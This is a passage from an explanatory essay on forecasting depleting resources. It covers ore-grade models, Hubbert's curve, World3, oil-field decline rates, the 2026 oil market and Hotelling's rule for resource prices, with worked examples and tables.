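Coal raises a different problem for Rogner's model, which assumes that coal companies will turn resources into reserves as they learn more, as oil companies generally have. Surveyors usually begin with the largest possible estimate of a coalfield and then subtract the seams that are too thin, too deep or beneath something that won't be moved. World coal reserves equalled more than 200 years of production between 1980 and 2000, but only about 100 years in 2014. Rising production explains part of that fall, but the reserve estimates also shrank. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi attribute at least a fifth of the decline in reserves to better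 knowledge and reporting.

### The reply that poorer ores hold more metal

Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, argue that a long balance between depletion and technology need not be luck. In their model of economic growth, rich deposits are rare, and poor ones contain far more metal in total. Growth increases demand for metal, which makes it worthwhile for companies to invest in equipment to extract the next lower grade of ore. This investment turns worthless rock into reserves.

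An invented example shows how the costs can stay level. Suppose that each new generation of equipment costs the same to develop and lowers the workable grade by a fifth, from 1 percent to 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51. Each generation lowers the grade by fewer percentage points than the last, so the technology has diminishing returns. But if each of the three grade bands opened up this way contains 100 million tons of copper, the development cost per ton doesn't change. This requires the amount of copper per percentage point of grade to rise as the grade falls, from 500 million tons in the first band to about 780 million in the third.

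The new equipment must also handle the poorer ore without raising the running cost per ton of metal. By the grade equation, the cost of handling rock has to fall by a fifth with each generation. Under these conditions companies can indefinitely extract more every year at a constant price.

Schwerhoff and Stuermer's model does not support Rogner's falling costs. Improvements in a factory build on one another, but in the model a mining technology suits one grade of ore and loses its value once that ore is gone, so companies must keep inventing just to stop costs from rising. This difference would explain why the real prices of minerals have mostly stayed within a narrow range while the price of solar modules collapsed. Progress in the model also depends on demand. Schwerhoff and Stuermer suggest that a rising carbon tax would weaken the incentive to develop better ways of extracting fossil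 fuels, whereas Rogner's companies would keep learning at the same rate.

The historical record broadly fits Schwerhoff and Stuermer's model. World extraction of non-renewable resources grew more than 6,000-fold, from 3.3 million tons in 1700 to 21 billion tons in 2015, and they find no general upward trend in prices. But they built the model to reproduce these facts, so the fit is not a test of it. The average price of the three fossil fuels has also risen noticeably since the 1970s, which they attribute to oil and gas producers' market power.

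Other models can fit the same history and give a different forecast. Schwerhoff and Stuermer describe one by Hart in which the price stays constant while companies can still move to fresh deposits near the surface. Once they have to dig deeper, extraction stops growing and the price rises in line with wages. During the first phase, a forecaster would see the same flat price and growing output that Schwerhoff and Stuermer set out to explain, and would need geological evidence to tell which model applies.

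### How much metal there is at each grade

The geology in Schwerhoff and Stuermer's model is based on a pattern that the geochemist Louis Ahrens proposed in the 1950s. In a given type of rock, the concentration of an element tends to follow a log-normal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Today's ores are in the thin, high-concentration tail. Mining lower grades means moving towards the peak, so each step down in grade reaches more metal than the last.

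The increase cannot go on forever, because the hump falls away below a certain grade. Schwerhoff and Stuermer present their version as a local approximation for this reason. For copper, the peak of the hump would be far below the grades now mined. The crust averages about 0.006 percent copper, while copper mines now typically work ore of around 0.6 percent, which is a hundred times richer.

In the 1970s the geologist Brian Skinner suggested that the amount of a scarce metal in the crust, plotted against ore grade, has two peaks rather than one. Ordinary rock contains nearly all of the world's copper, but as single atoms trapped inside common minerals. A small fraction has collected in separate copper minerals, which processing plants can cheaply separate from crushed rock and concentrate. If Skinner is right, the amount of copper available at each grade would first grow as miners moved to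 poorer ores, then shrink, and grow again only near the crust's average grade.

What Skinner called the mineralogical barrier lies between the humps, at roughly 0.1 percent for copper. Below it, a plant would have to break down the host mineral chemically to free the metal, which takes far more energy. The cost per ton of rock would jump as each ton yielded less copper. The barrier would not apply to iron and aluminium, which are common enough to form large parts of ordinary minerals.

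Nobody has settled whether the gap between the humps exists. Companies test rock where they hope to mine it, so evidence is scarcest for the low grades that could answer the question. Experience with richer ore cannot answer it either, because distributions with one hump and with two would look much the same at high grades.

That experience has been favourable so far, since copper reserves have kept growing and copper has not clearly become more expensive. Australian ore grades for most metals have declined since the nineteenth century, according to research cited by the Productivity Commission. Copper's average grade in Australia, however, showed no strong downward trend between the early 1970s and 2006–07, though it fell significantly from the mid-1990s. A forecaster would therefore project a steep decline in copper grade from a record starting in 1994, but might project none if the record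 started in 1971.

The total amount in the crust is much less reassuring for fossil fuels. Schwerhoff and Stuermer's estimate includes all organic carbon in the crust, most of which is thinly scattered through rock. A society might use a great deal of energy to obtain copper it needed, but it would gain nothing by using more than a barrel's worth of energy to extract a barrel of fuel.

Skinner's barrier matters more to a copper forecast the longer the forecast's horizon. An average grade of 0.6 percent would fall to the barrier, at 0.1 percent, in about 119 years if it declined by 1.5 percent a year, and in 59 years if it declined by 3 percent a year. If the cost of handling rock keeps falling by 2 percent a year, copper would cost 45 percent less than now when the grade reaches the barrier in the first case, and 83 percent more in the second. A 20-year forecast therefore depends mainly on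 the rates of change in grade and rock cost, and hardly at all on whether the barrier exists. A 50-year forecast with the faster decline ends at a grade of 0.13 percent, close enough to the barrier that the forecaster should add a case in which rock costs stop falling and begin to rise.

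## Projecting output from a finite stock

Forecasters of output have to estimate how much of a resource producers can ever extract, then assume how quickly they will extract it. The methods range from dividing one number by another to modelling thousands of separate oil fields.

### The reserves-to-production ratio

The simplest method divides reserves by yearly output. Copper reserves of 980 million tons and output of 23 million tons give a ratio of 43 years, which people often take to be the time until copper runs out.

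American oil reserves have equalled roughly ten years of output for most of the past century, because companies keep adding reserves to replace the oil they pump. Anyone who treated that ratio as the number of years left would have wrongly forecast, in almost any of those years, that the country would run out of oil within about a decade.

The ratio also rises when output falls for reasons unrelated to geology. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that between March and September 2026, during the war in Iran, world oil output averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. That is a drop of 7 or 8 percent, so even without new discoveries, reserves that would have lasted 50 years at the old rate would seem to last about 54.

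*The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the hard limit on a resource, the total amount that exists, from soft limits, which come from practical difficulties such as access. It counts reserves as a soft limit. Producers reach soft limits much sooner, but these limits can change.

### How long a stock lasts if output grows

Let *R* be the stock, *P* this year's output and *g* the yearly growth rate. If output grows continuously, total extraction after *T* years is P(e^(gT) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to *R* gives the lifetime of the stock:

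lifetime = ln(1 + gR/P) / g

The earlier copper table uses this formula, except that output there grows in yearly steps, which makes its lifetimes slightly longer. The next table assumes growth of 3.5 percent a year.

| Years the stock would last at constant output | Years if output grows 3.5% a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 102 |
| 2,000 | 122 |
| 10,000 | 167 |

Doubling the 1,000-year stock makes it last only about 19 years longer. For any large stock, a doubling adds close to ln(2)/g years, where g is the growth rate of output. This is the time output takes to double. The growth rate therefore affects how long the stock lasts much more than the size of the stock does.

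*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, includes this calculation for 19 resources. Copper reserves would last 36 years at constant output, but only 21 years if output kept growing by 4.6 percent a year. At that growth rate, five times the known reserves would last 48 years, until about 2020.

Copper output has grown by about 2.4 percent a year since 1970, roughly half the assumed rate. Even the fivefold allowance was slightly too small, because production since 1970 plus today's reserves comes to about six times the 1970 reserves. The error in the growth rate mattered more. The book presented these lifetimes as an illustration of exponential growth, though many readers took them as forecasts.

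### Jevons and British coal

Jevons had made much the same calculation in *The Coal Question* (1865). British mines produced 83.6 million tons of coal in 1861, and Jevons put the growth rate at 3.5 percent a year. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that about 83.5 billion tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface, almost exactly 1,000 years' supply at the 1861 rate. If growth continued, Britain would need 2.6 billion tons a year by 1961 and more than 100 billion tons in total by 1970, more than Hull's entire estimate.

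Jevons used these figures to show that the growth would have to stop. He expected rising costs to stop it before the mines were empty. As miners dug deeper, coal would become more expensive, and British manufacturers would lose their advantage to countries with cheaper coal, above all the United States. He expected people to notice the slowdown within a century.

British coal output grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year until 1913, when it peaked at 287 million tons. At 3.5 percent a year, it would have reached 500 million tons by then. In 1961 British mines produced about 190 million tons, 7 percent of the amount in Jevons's table for that year.

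Jevons was therefore right that growth would end within a century, and partly right about the reason. Output per miner was already falling in the decades before 1913, as one would expect if the seams were getting harder to work. But the later decline was due more to falling demand. Foreign customers bought less British coal, while oil and then natural gas replaced it at home. Jevons had considered petroleum and dismissed it as a substitute. Britain's last deep coal mine closed in 2015, with well over half of the coal in Hull's estimate still in the ground.

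### Hubbert's curve

Output cannot grow exponentially until the day the stock runs out. The geologist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, proposed that it rises, peaks and declines along a bell-shaped curve. In the standard version, *Q* is the amount extracted so far, *U* is the total that producers will ever recover, and *r* is the growth rate of output while the resource is still almost untouched:

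yearly output = rQ(1 − Q/U)

At first the term in brackets is close to 1, and output grows by about *r* a year. The term shrinks as producers use up the stock, and eventually this outweighs the growth in *Q*. Output is highest when Q(1 − Q/U) is highest, which happens at Q = U/2. The peak therefore comes when producers have extracted half of the recoverable total, and output at the peak is rU/4. Solving the equation for time gives

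years until the peak = ln((U − Q)/Q) / r

While *Q* is small compared with *U*, doubling *U* delays the peak by about ln(2)/r years, or only about ten years if output grows 7 percent a year. If producers have already extracted a tenth of the original estimate, the delay is slightly longer, at 10.7 years.

Doubling *U* hardly changes the date of the peak, but it doubles both output at the peak and the total amount that people can use. Believers in an early peak have often cited only the small change in date to argue that new discoveries hardly matter. The equation has no term for price or technology, so a forecaster has to include their effects in the estimate of *U*.

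### The forecasts of 1956

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) forecast that American oil output would peak in about 1965 if producers eventually recovered a total of 150 billion barrels, or in about 1970 if they recovered 200 billion. He said the extra 50 billion barrels equalled eight East Texas oil fields (quoted in *refining peak oil rosy scenario part 2*, 2010). Hubbert drew the curves by hand so that the area under each matched the assumed total, and adopted the logistic equation only later.

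Other experts expected far more oil. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists estimates from the following decade, including 650 billion barrels from two US Geological Survey geologists in 1963 and up to 1,000 billion implied by a 1962 letter from one of them. The table shows the equation's results for each total, assuming that producers had extracted 52 billion barrels by the end of 1955 and that *r* was 6 percent, the rate *Hubbert peak theory* gives for Hubbert's curves.

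| Recoverable total (billion barrels) | Year of peak | Output at peak (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1966 | 6 |
| 200 | 1973 | 8 |
| 650 | 1996 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 2004 | 41 |

Raising the total from 150 to 1,000 billion barrels delays the peak by only 38 years but makes it almost seven times as high.

American output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and this made Hubbert famous. The success is less impressive than it sounds, because he had published two dates and people remember the one that was right. It is also unclear which total he thought more likely. *Hubbert peak theory* treats 150 billion barrels as his main estimate and 200 billion as an upper bound, while AAPG Explorer's *hubberts curve piqued interest* says he considered 150 billion too low and arbitrarily added another 50 billion. Still, his forecast of a peak by about 1970 was far better than any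 forecast based on the Survey's totals would have been. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* describes the long conflict that followed between Hubbert and Vincent McKelvey, who became the Survey's director in 1971.

The forecast was less accurate after the peak. With a total of 200 billion barrels and a peak in 1970, the equation gives 2.8 million barrels a day for 2008, but actual output was about 5 million. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to release oil from shale and other dense rock. American output passed its 1970 record in 2018. In 2025 it averaged 13.7 million barrels a day, about 12 times what the equation gives for that year. The country has now produced well over 200 billion barrels.

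Hubbert's other forecasts failed sooner. He expected American natural gas output to peak in about 1970 at 14 trillion cubic feet a year. It peaked in 1973 at about 22 trillion, and shale gas has since raised it far above that. He also expected world oil output to peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, or 34 million a day. Actual output in 2000 was more than twice that and still growing.

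### Output in late 2026

American crude output reached a record 14.088 million barrels a day in the week ending 27 November 2026, according to government figures reported in Life.ru's *Добыча нефти в США достигла рекорда в 14,088 млн баррелей в сутки* (2026).

Even forecasters looking one year ahead had not expected this. In January, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) forecast that output would fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. By October, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast 14.3 million for the same year. Higher prices explain much of the change. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports that American crude averaged $84 a barrel through August, up from $65 in 2025. Companies in the two largest basins of the Permian, the main shale region, needed $63 to $69 to break even. Alaska's output is also growing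 after decades of decline, and another EIA forecast (2026) projects a 13 percent rise there in 2027.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries on energy, forecasts that world oil supply will average about 105 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter of 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*, 2026). This figure includes other liquid fuels as well as crude, so it is not directly comparable with the American number.

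Because of the war, world supply in October was 2.9 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. The EIA estimates that producers around the Persian Gulf had halted 10.9 million barrels a day of output at the worst point, in May. The IEA expects world supply to reach a record 108.1 million barrels a day in 2027 (崔, 2026, *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*). A forecaster who fitted a bell curve to world output through 2026 could easily mistake the effect of the war for a peak.

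### Testing the bell curve on many regions

Adam Brandt's *Testing Hubbert* (2007) compared how well bell curves, straight lines and exponential curves, in symmetric and asymmetric versions, fitted output from 139 oil-producing regions, ranging from American states to whole continents. The bell curve fitted many regions reasonably well, but others followed a different shape. Output from larger regions was no closer to a bell curve than output from smaller ones, although supporters of the method had often claimed that irregularities would average out over larger areas. In most regions that had passed their peak, output had risen faster than it later fell.

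This asymmetry undermines the rule that the peak comes at the halfway point. If output rises exponentially by a fraction *g* a year and then falls by a fraction *d*, the share of the total extracted before the peak is d/(g + d). With a rise of 8 percent a year and a decline of 3 percent, the peak comes when producers have extracted only 27 percent of the total. A forecaster who expected the peak at the halfway point would predict growth long after it had ended, and one who saw the peak and assumed that half the oil was gone would greatly underestimate what remained.

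The publicly funded UK Energy Research Centre reviewed more than 500 studies in *Global Oil Depletion* (2009). It concluded that conventional oil output would probably peak before 2030, with a significant risk of a peak before 2020. It also warned that fitting curves to past output or discoveries tends to underestimate the recoverable total, and that different curves can fit the same data almost equally well but imply very different totals.

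The review's forecast covered only conventional oil, which flows from ordinary wells without the methods that shale needs. Total oil output kept growing after 2009, but conventional output has grown very little. The IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025) puts the conventional share of output at 97 percent in 2000 and 77 percent in 2024, while total output rose by about a third. That implies conventional output grew by only around 6 percent in 24 years. The review was therefore close to right about conventional oil, but its forecast would have been little help to someone who needed to predict total output.

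Suppose that miners have extracted about 900 million tons of copper so far, and that *r* is set so that the equation reproduces today's output of 23 million tons a year. If only the present reserves remain, output will peak in less than two years. If all 5 billion tons of identified and undiscovered resources are recoverable, it will peak in about 57 years at 44 million tons a year. Both projections use the same equation, and past output gives little help in choosing between them.

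Some forecasters still treat present reserves as the whole remaining stock. Mazza and Canuto (2022), in *Depletion of fossil fuel reserves and projections of CO2 concentration*, fit bell-shaped curves to oil, gas and coal output and set the area under the rest of each curve equal to reserves as estimated in 2020. They conclude that some of the carbon dioxide projections used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are far too high. The same procedure would have failed for copper in 1970, because miners have already extracted far more than that year's reserves. High projections may well still be wrong for other reasons, such as falling demand.

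### World3 and the capital that extraction absorbs

Hubbert's curve treats a resource in isolation, whereas World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, links resources to the rest of the economy. It combines all non-renewable resources into one stock, large enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. As the stock shrinks, obtaining each unit takes more machinery, leaving less for making everything else.

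In simplified form, with *f* as the share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources, the model calculates

industrial output = capital × (1 − f) / 3

About a fourteenth of the capital wears out each year. If society invests a share *s* of industrial output in new industrial capital, that capital grows by

s(1 − f)/3 − 1/14

The first two columns of the table show values of *f* from the original model. The third applies the growth formula with an investment share of 35 percent, chosen for illustration.

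| Share of the resource left | Share of capital used to obtain it | Yearly growth of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | +3.9% |
| 50% | 10% | +3.4% |
| 40% | 20% | +2.2% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.3% |
| 20% | 70% | −3.6% |

Growth slows only a little until more than half of the resource is gone, then turns into decline while 30 percent is still in the ground. In the book's standard run, this mechanism makes industrial output collapse in the first half of the twenty-first century. If the initial stock is doubled, the economy grows for longer, but pollution then makes it collapse.

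William Nordhaus, whose criticism of Wright's law appeared earlier, was also among the best-known critics of these models. In 1973 he attacked World3's predecessor for using relationships untested against data. His 1992 paper *Lethal Model 2* criticized World3 for leaving out the steady technical progress and price-driven substitution that have let economies cope with scarcity before. Nordhaus estimated that limits on resources and the environment would reduce annual economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points, a real loss but far short of a collapse.

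The results in the table depend heavily on technical progress. Suppose better equipment reduces the capital needed for extraction by 1 percent a year, which is at the low end of the Australian estimates of mining progress. After 50 years, extraction with 30 percent of the resource left would take 30 percent of capital instead of 50 percent. Capital would then grow by 1.0 percent a year instead of shrinking by 1.3 percent. The standard run allows for no such progress, so it amounts to a forecast that depletion will outweigh technical progress. The historical balance between the two gives little support for that forecast, but does not guarantee the opposite.

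Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted World3 to recent data in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). Their version matches the historical record better than the original and moves some peaks later, but industrial output in the model still collapses as resources run short.

The better fit is weak evidence for the collapse. In the original table, *f* stays at 5 percent until 40 percent of the resource is gone, so an economy in that range grows the same way whether the later rise in *f* is steep, gentle or absent. Matching several decades of growth therefore cannot test the part of the model that causes the decline. A better test would be whether mining and drilling are taking a growing share of the world's capital.

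### Building a forecast from separate fields

Oil analysts can project a country's output field by field, which avoids having to choose a curve for the whole country. They start with each field's current output, reduce it each year by a decline rate, and add the expected output from projects under construction, discovered but undeveloped fields, and future discoveries.

The IEA based its 2025 decline rates on the production records of about 15,000 oil and gas fields. After peaking, output from conventional oil fields falls by an average of 5.6 percent a year, but the rate varies greatly.

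| Type of oil field | Average yearly decline after the peak |
|---|---|
| Supergiant | 2.7% |
| Small | More than 11.6% |
| Onshore | 4.2% |
| Deep offshore | 10.3% |
| Middle East | 1.8% |
| Europe | 9.7% |

A single average decline rate can understate future output because the fast-declining fields soon make up a smaller share of the total. For example, a country that gets half its output from supergiant fields and half from small ones has an average decline rate of about 7.2 percent a year. Applying that rate for ten years leaves 48 percent of current output. Projecting each group separately leaves 53 percent, and by then the average decline has slowed to about 5.2 percent a year.

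These are observed rates, from fields where companies kept spending on new wells and repairs. The natural decline rate is an estimate of how fast output would fall if all such investment stopped. For world oil output, it is about 8 percent a year over the next decade, a loss of roughly 5.5 million barrels a day each year. A forecast that assumes normal investment but uses the natural rate would show output falling too fast. The difference between 8 and 5.6 percent is only a rough measure of the effect of investment, because the higher figure includes shale and the lower one covers only conventional fields past their peak.

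Shale output would fall by more than 35 percent in the first year without investment and by a further 15 percent in the second. The record American output of 2026 therefore depends on continual drilling. If low prices stopped drilling, output would drop within months, even with much oil left in the rock. Output can also recover quickly, which is why the forecast for 2027 changed so much between January and October.

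Keeping world oil output at its present level until 2050 would take more than 45 million barrels a day from new conventional fields, according to the IEA. Companies could get about 28 million of that from 230 billion barrels they have found but not yet approved for development. The other 18 million would have to come from new discoveries, and companies would need to find about 10 billion barrels a year, slightly more than they have been finding.

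That result is sensitive to the decline rate. Existing fields that produce 100 million barrels a day would produce 24 million after 25 years if they declined by 5.6 percent a year, and 31 million if they declined by 4.6 percent. The difference of 7 million barrels a day is more than a third of the output that the IEA says must come from discoveries.

Maintaining output has also become more expensive. Companies have spent about $500 billion a year since 2019 to offset the decline of their fields, and Argus Media's *Higher spending needed to maintain oil, gas output* (2025) reports that $360 billion would have been enough at the decline rates of the 1980s. The increase is evidence of depletion, although part of it arose because companies chose to move to shale, where they can recover their money quickly.

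Detailed field data do not guarantee a good forecast. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère used records of thousands of fields to forecast that world output of conventional oil would start to decline before 2010. They had much better data than Hubbert but, like him, they gave little weight to oil that was not yet profitable to extract.

Counting fields works best for forecasts that look no further ahead than the time it takes to develop a field. A new conventional project now takes almost 20 years from exploration licence to first oil, so most of the conventional fields that will produce in the next decade are already known. Shale wells take much less time, and a forecaster can't list the wells that companies will drill five years from now. For shale, it is better to forecast drilling from prices and costs, then calculate output from the typical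 decline of a well.

### When demand falls first

Output can also peak because people want less of the resource. In 2025 the IEA said that fossil fuel use was on course to peak within the decade under existing policies, and the Trump administration attacked the agency for this view (Evans, 2025, *IEA reiterates ‘no new oil and gas needed’*). If demand fell fast enough to limit global warming to 1.5°C, the world would not need to invest in new oil and gas projects.

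Decline rates allow a direct comparison of supply and demand. Suppose that demand is now 100 units, existing fields supply all of it, and their output declines by 5.6 percent a year. After ten years, they produce 56 units.

| Yearly change in demand | Demand after 10 years | Output needed from new sources |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 110 | 54 |
| 0% | 100 | 44 |
| −3% | 74 | 18 |
| −5.6% | 56 | 0 |

In the last two rows, output has already peaked for reasons other than depletion. Companies would leave oil in the ground that they know how to extract. Fitting a Hubbert curve to such a record would mean treating the decline as a sign that the recoverable total was small.

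Prices can help show why output peaked. A peak caused by depletion should come with rising extraction costs and persistently high prices, while one caused by weak demand should come with low prices and idle wells. But output can also fall and prices rise without depletion, as happened in 2026, when the war kept oil from reaching buyers. The EIA estimated in October that Brent crude, the main international benchmark, would average $96 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025. High prices also reduced demand, and electric and more efficient vehicles held back its recovery. A forecaster should therefore also check how much capacity producers have shut in and whether new projects are becoming more expensive.

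For a forecast of more than a few years, it is safer to project demand and possible supply separately and take the lower of the two in each year. This would have helped Jevons. His estimate of the coal in the ground exceeded everything Britain went on to mine, but he had no forecast of how much coal people would still want once they could burn oil and gas.

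## Projecting the price of a depleting resource

The price of a mineral is its extraction cost plus a scarcity rent, which depends on what owners expect to gain by waiting to extract it. The standard theory of how that rent changes comes from Harold Hotelling's *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931).

### Selling now or selling later

Suppose a mine's ore sells for $100 a ton and costs $80 to extract, which leaves a rent of $20. The owner can sell a ton today, put the $20 in the bank at 5 percent interest and have $21 next year. Or the owner can leave the ton in the ground and sell it next year.

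If owners expected next year's rent to be $23, they would hold back their ore. Today's price would rise, and next year's would fall because they would have more to sell then. If they expected the rent to stay at $20, they would rush to sell now, which would push today's price down. Owners have no reason to change their plans only when waiting pays exactly as much as selling, which means a rent of $21 next year. The same argument applies to every later year, so the rent rises at the rate of interest *r*:

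rent in year *t* = rent today × (1 + r)^t

Hotelling was answering conservationists who thought private owners would use up minerals too quickly. Under this rule, competing owners extract at the best rate for society, provided the interest rate reflects how much society values the future and markets have no other serious faults.

In the simplest version of the theory, extraction costs nothing and the whole price is rent. At 5 percent interest, the price would rise about 130-fold in a century. Kronenberg (2008) calls this version "clearly refuted" by the evidence. *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?* (Schmidt, 1988) finds no real rise in the prices of important exhaustible resources over the preceding century.

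Livernois (2009) explains in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* that the rule also changes if extraction leaves poorer deposits behind. If leaving a ton in the ground saves the owner 40 cents in next year's digging costs, the $20 rent has to rise by only 60 cents, or 3 percent instead of 5, for the owner to gain $1 by waiting. If costs rise steeply enough, the rent can even shrink, and it reaches zero when the remaining ore costs as much to extract as buyers will pay.

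### A price that falls before it rises

A rising rent does not always mean a rising price, because better technology may be lowering the extraction cost. In the table, the extraction cost falls by 2 percent a year and the rent rises by 5 percent. The last column shows the price if the rent starts at only $5 and the extraction cost at $95.

| Year | Extraction cost | Rent | Price | Price with a starting rent of $5 |
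|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $20 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $65 | $33 | $98 | $86 |
| 20 | $53 | $53 | $106 | $77 |
| 30 | $44 | $86 | $130 | $73 |

With a starting rent of $20, the price reaches its lowest point in year 7 and then climbs. A forecaster who extended the trend of the first decade would project a fall to $94 by year 30, when the price actually rises to $130. Over that first decade, the rent grows from a fifth of the price to a third, which would be a clear warning to anyone who could observe it.

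With a starting rent of $5, the price falls for 30 years before it starts to rise, and it is still below $100 in year 50. Decades of falling prices are therefore consistent with Hotelling's rule, which makes the rule hard to test with price records.

### A substitute that caps the price

Hotelling's rule determines how fast the rent rises, but not its initial level. In 1973 Nordhaus proposed a way to calculate that level using a *backstop technology*, a substitute that costs more than the resource does today but is available in practically unlimited amounts. Nobody will pay more for the resource than for the backstop, so the backstop's cost caps the resource's price. In the potato field example, rice is the backstop, and buyers switch to it once a bag of potatoes costs more than $5.

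Owners will want to have sold their last ton by the time the price reaches the cap. If that happens in *T* years, working backwards gives

rent today = (cost of backstop − extraction cost in year *T*) / (1 + r)^T

Suppose the backstop costs $200, extraction costs stay at $80 and interest is 5 percent. Today's rent is $17 if the switch is 40 years away, $6.40 if it is 60 years away, and 91 cents if it is a century away. A large stock therefore makes today's rent small, however valuable the last ton will be.

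A cheaper backstop lowers the price of the resource before anyone switches to it. If the backstop's expected cost dropped from $200 to $150 and the switch stayed 40 years away, today's rent would drop from $17 to $10. In practice, the lower price would increase sales and bring the switch forward, which would offset some of the fall.

The backstop's cost also has to be forecast. Nordhaus had in mind nuclear breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, but nuclear power became more expensive in the following decades. Solar power is now a better candidate, at least for electricity. Way and colleagues suggest that competition from solar could push fossil fuel prices down, though only at much lower output, with only the cheapest producers still in business.

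Some resources have no known backstop. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, gives the example of phosphorus, which every living thing needs and which has only one significant mineral source. Ayres thinks there is probably enough ore for a couple of hundred years. At 5 percent interest, a dollar of rent 200 years from now is worth less than a hundredth of a cent today, so the present price of phosphorus would barely reflect a shortage that far off.

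### The search for U-shaped prices

In a 1982 study of 11 metals and fuels from 1870 to 1978, Margaret Slade looked for prices that fell and then rose. Many seemed to have reached their lowest point in the 1960s and risen in the 1970s. Slade explained this with a model like the example above, in which technology lowers the price at first, but depletion and rising rent eventually outweigh its effect.

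The data ended soon after the first oil shock, which was a bad endpoint for fitting a curve with a single bend. If prices are high in the final years, such a curve turns upwards whether or not the rise will last.

Peter Berck and Michael Roberts repeated the analysis in 1996 with 13 more years of data. They found that most of the prices behaved like random walks, so the data gave no statistical reason to think prices had passed their lowest point. They also found no conclusive evidence that yearly price changes were becoming positive.

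Later tests gave different results, as Livernois describes. A sudden break in a trend can make a series look like a random walk when it is not. Ahrens and Sharma allowed for breaks in 1929, 1939 and 1945, and could then reject the random walk for six of the 11 prices. Lee, List and Strazicich estimated the dates of the breaks from the data and rejected it for all 11. They found more falling trends than rising ones, but prices also jumped up or down between one trend and the next. Only the prices of oil, gas and possibly nickel looked V-shaped.

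A model that allows more breaks fits the past better but is less useful for forecasting, because the forecaster has to predict the next break. Most of the 11 prices were falling when those data ended in 1990. They kept falling for about a decade, but all except coal rose steeply after 2001.

In a 1999 study of American oil, coal and gas prices over periods of up to 127 years, Robert Pindyck found that prices tended to return slowly to a trend line that itself shifted over time. This gives forecasters some support for expecting an unusually high price to fall, but not for projecting a smooth U-shaped price path.

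Lin and Wagner (2007) extended Slade's model so that the effects of depletion and technology on cost could cancel out exactly. According to Livernois, their data for 1970 to 2004 were consistent with exact cancellation. But prices are so volatile that failing to find a difference between the two effects is only weak evidence that they balance exactly.

### Why Hotelling's rule fits poorly

Testing the rule directly requires data on rent, which researchers usually have to calculate by subtracting an estimated extraction cost from the price. Scott Farrow did this with confidential monthly records from one underground mine for 1975 to 1981. Under the rule, the rent should have grown at the rate of interest, but the implied interest rate was negative. A study of 14 Canadian copper mines also contradicted the rule.

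The rule did much better in Livernois, Thille and Zhang's study of old-growth forests in the American Pacific Northwest. These trees are several hundred years old, so they are effectively a non-renewable stock. Logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut them, and the winning bids are a good measure of rent. The bids implied a believable interest rate of 8.6 percent, although they were too volatile for a strong test. Livernois suggests that the rule worked better here partly because nobody was discovering more old-growth forest.

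#### Discoveries

New discoveries repeatedly lower mineral rents. In the backstop example, a discovery that delayed the switch to the backstop from 40 years away to 60 would immediately cut the rent from $17 to $6.40. The rent would then rise again at 5 percent a year until the next discovery.

Livernois gives an example from oil. In 1987 the US Geological Survey estimated at most a 5 percent chance that as much as 222 billion barrels remained to be discovered and developed. The world pumped 478 billion barrels over the next two decades, yet proved reserves still exceeded 1,000 billion barrels at the end.

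Livernois simulated 100 years of prices to show how unexpected discoveries affect a price record. The simulated prices followed Hotelling's rule, with improving technology, four unexpected additions to reserves and small random shocks. The first 50 or 60 years do not resemble the textbook path. Prices form a rough U only over the full century, after the discoveries have dwindled.

#### Small rents

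If rent is a small part of the price, it will have little effect on the price even if it follows the rule perfectly. Robert Cairns estimated that rent was at most 5 percent of the value of Canadian nickel in the 1970s, when known reserves were about 70 times yearly extraction. At 5 percent interest, a dollar received in 70 years is worth about 3 cents today, so the theory would predict a small rent. A later study found a large gap between the price and extraction cost of nickel, but attributed most of it to the dominant producer's market power.

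In *Hotelling Takedown*, Giberson highlights a 2011 paper in which Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro question the common assumption that rent makes up much of the price of oil and coal.

#### Limits on capacity

Hotelling's owner can sell everything today or nothing, but an oil company cannot empty a field in a year, because output depends on underground pressure and the number of wells. Suppose a field's output falls by a fraction *d* each year and the profit on each barrel stays constant. The average barrel in the ground is then worth

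value = profit per barrel × d / (d + r)

If output declines by 5.6 percent a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, a barrel in the ground is worth 53 percent of the profit on a barrel sold today. It would be worth 100 percent if owners could freely choose when to sell and the rule held. Prices in actual sales of reserves are closer to the lower figure. The economist Morris Adelman found that oil companies valued developed reserves at about half the profit per barrel, and a study of gold mines put the figure at about 70 percent.

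#### Insecure ownership and imperfect foresight

Waiting is also less attractive to owners who might lose the resource. If a company sees a 10 percent chance each year that a government will seize its field without compensation, the rent must rise by nearly 17 percent a year to make waiting worthwhile. The company will therefore pump faster, which lowers the price now and raises it later.

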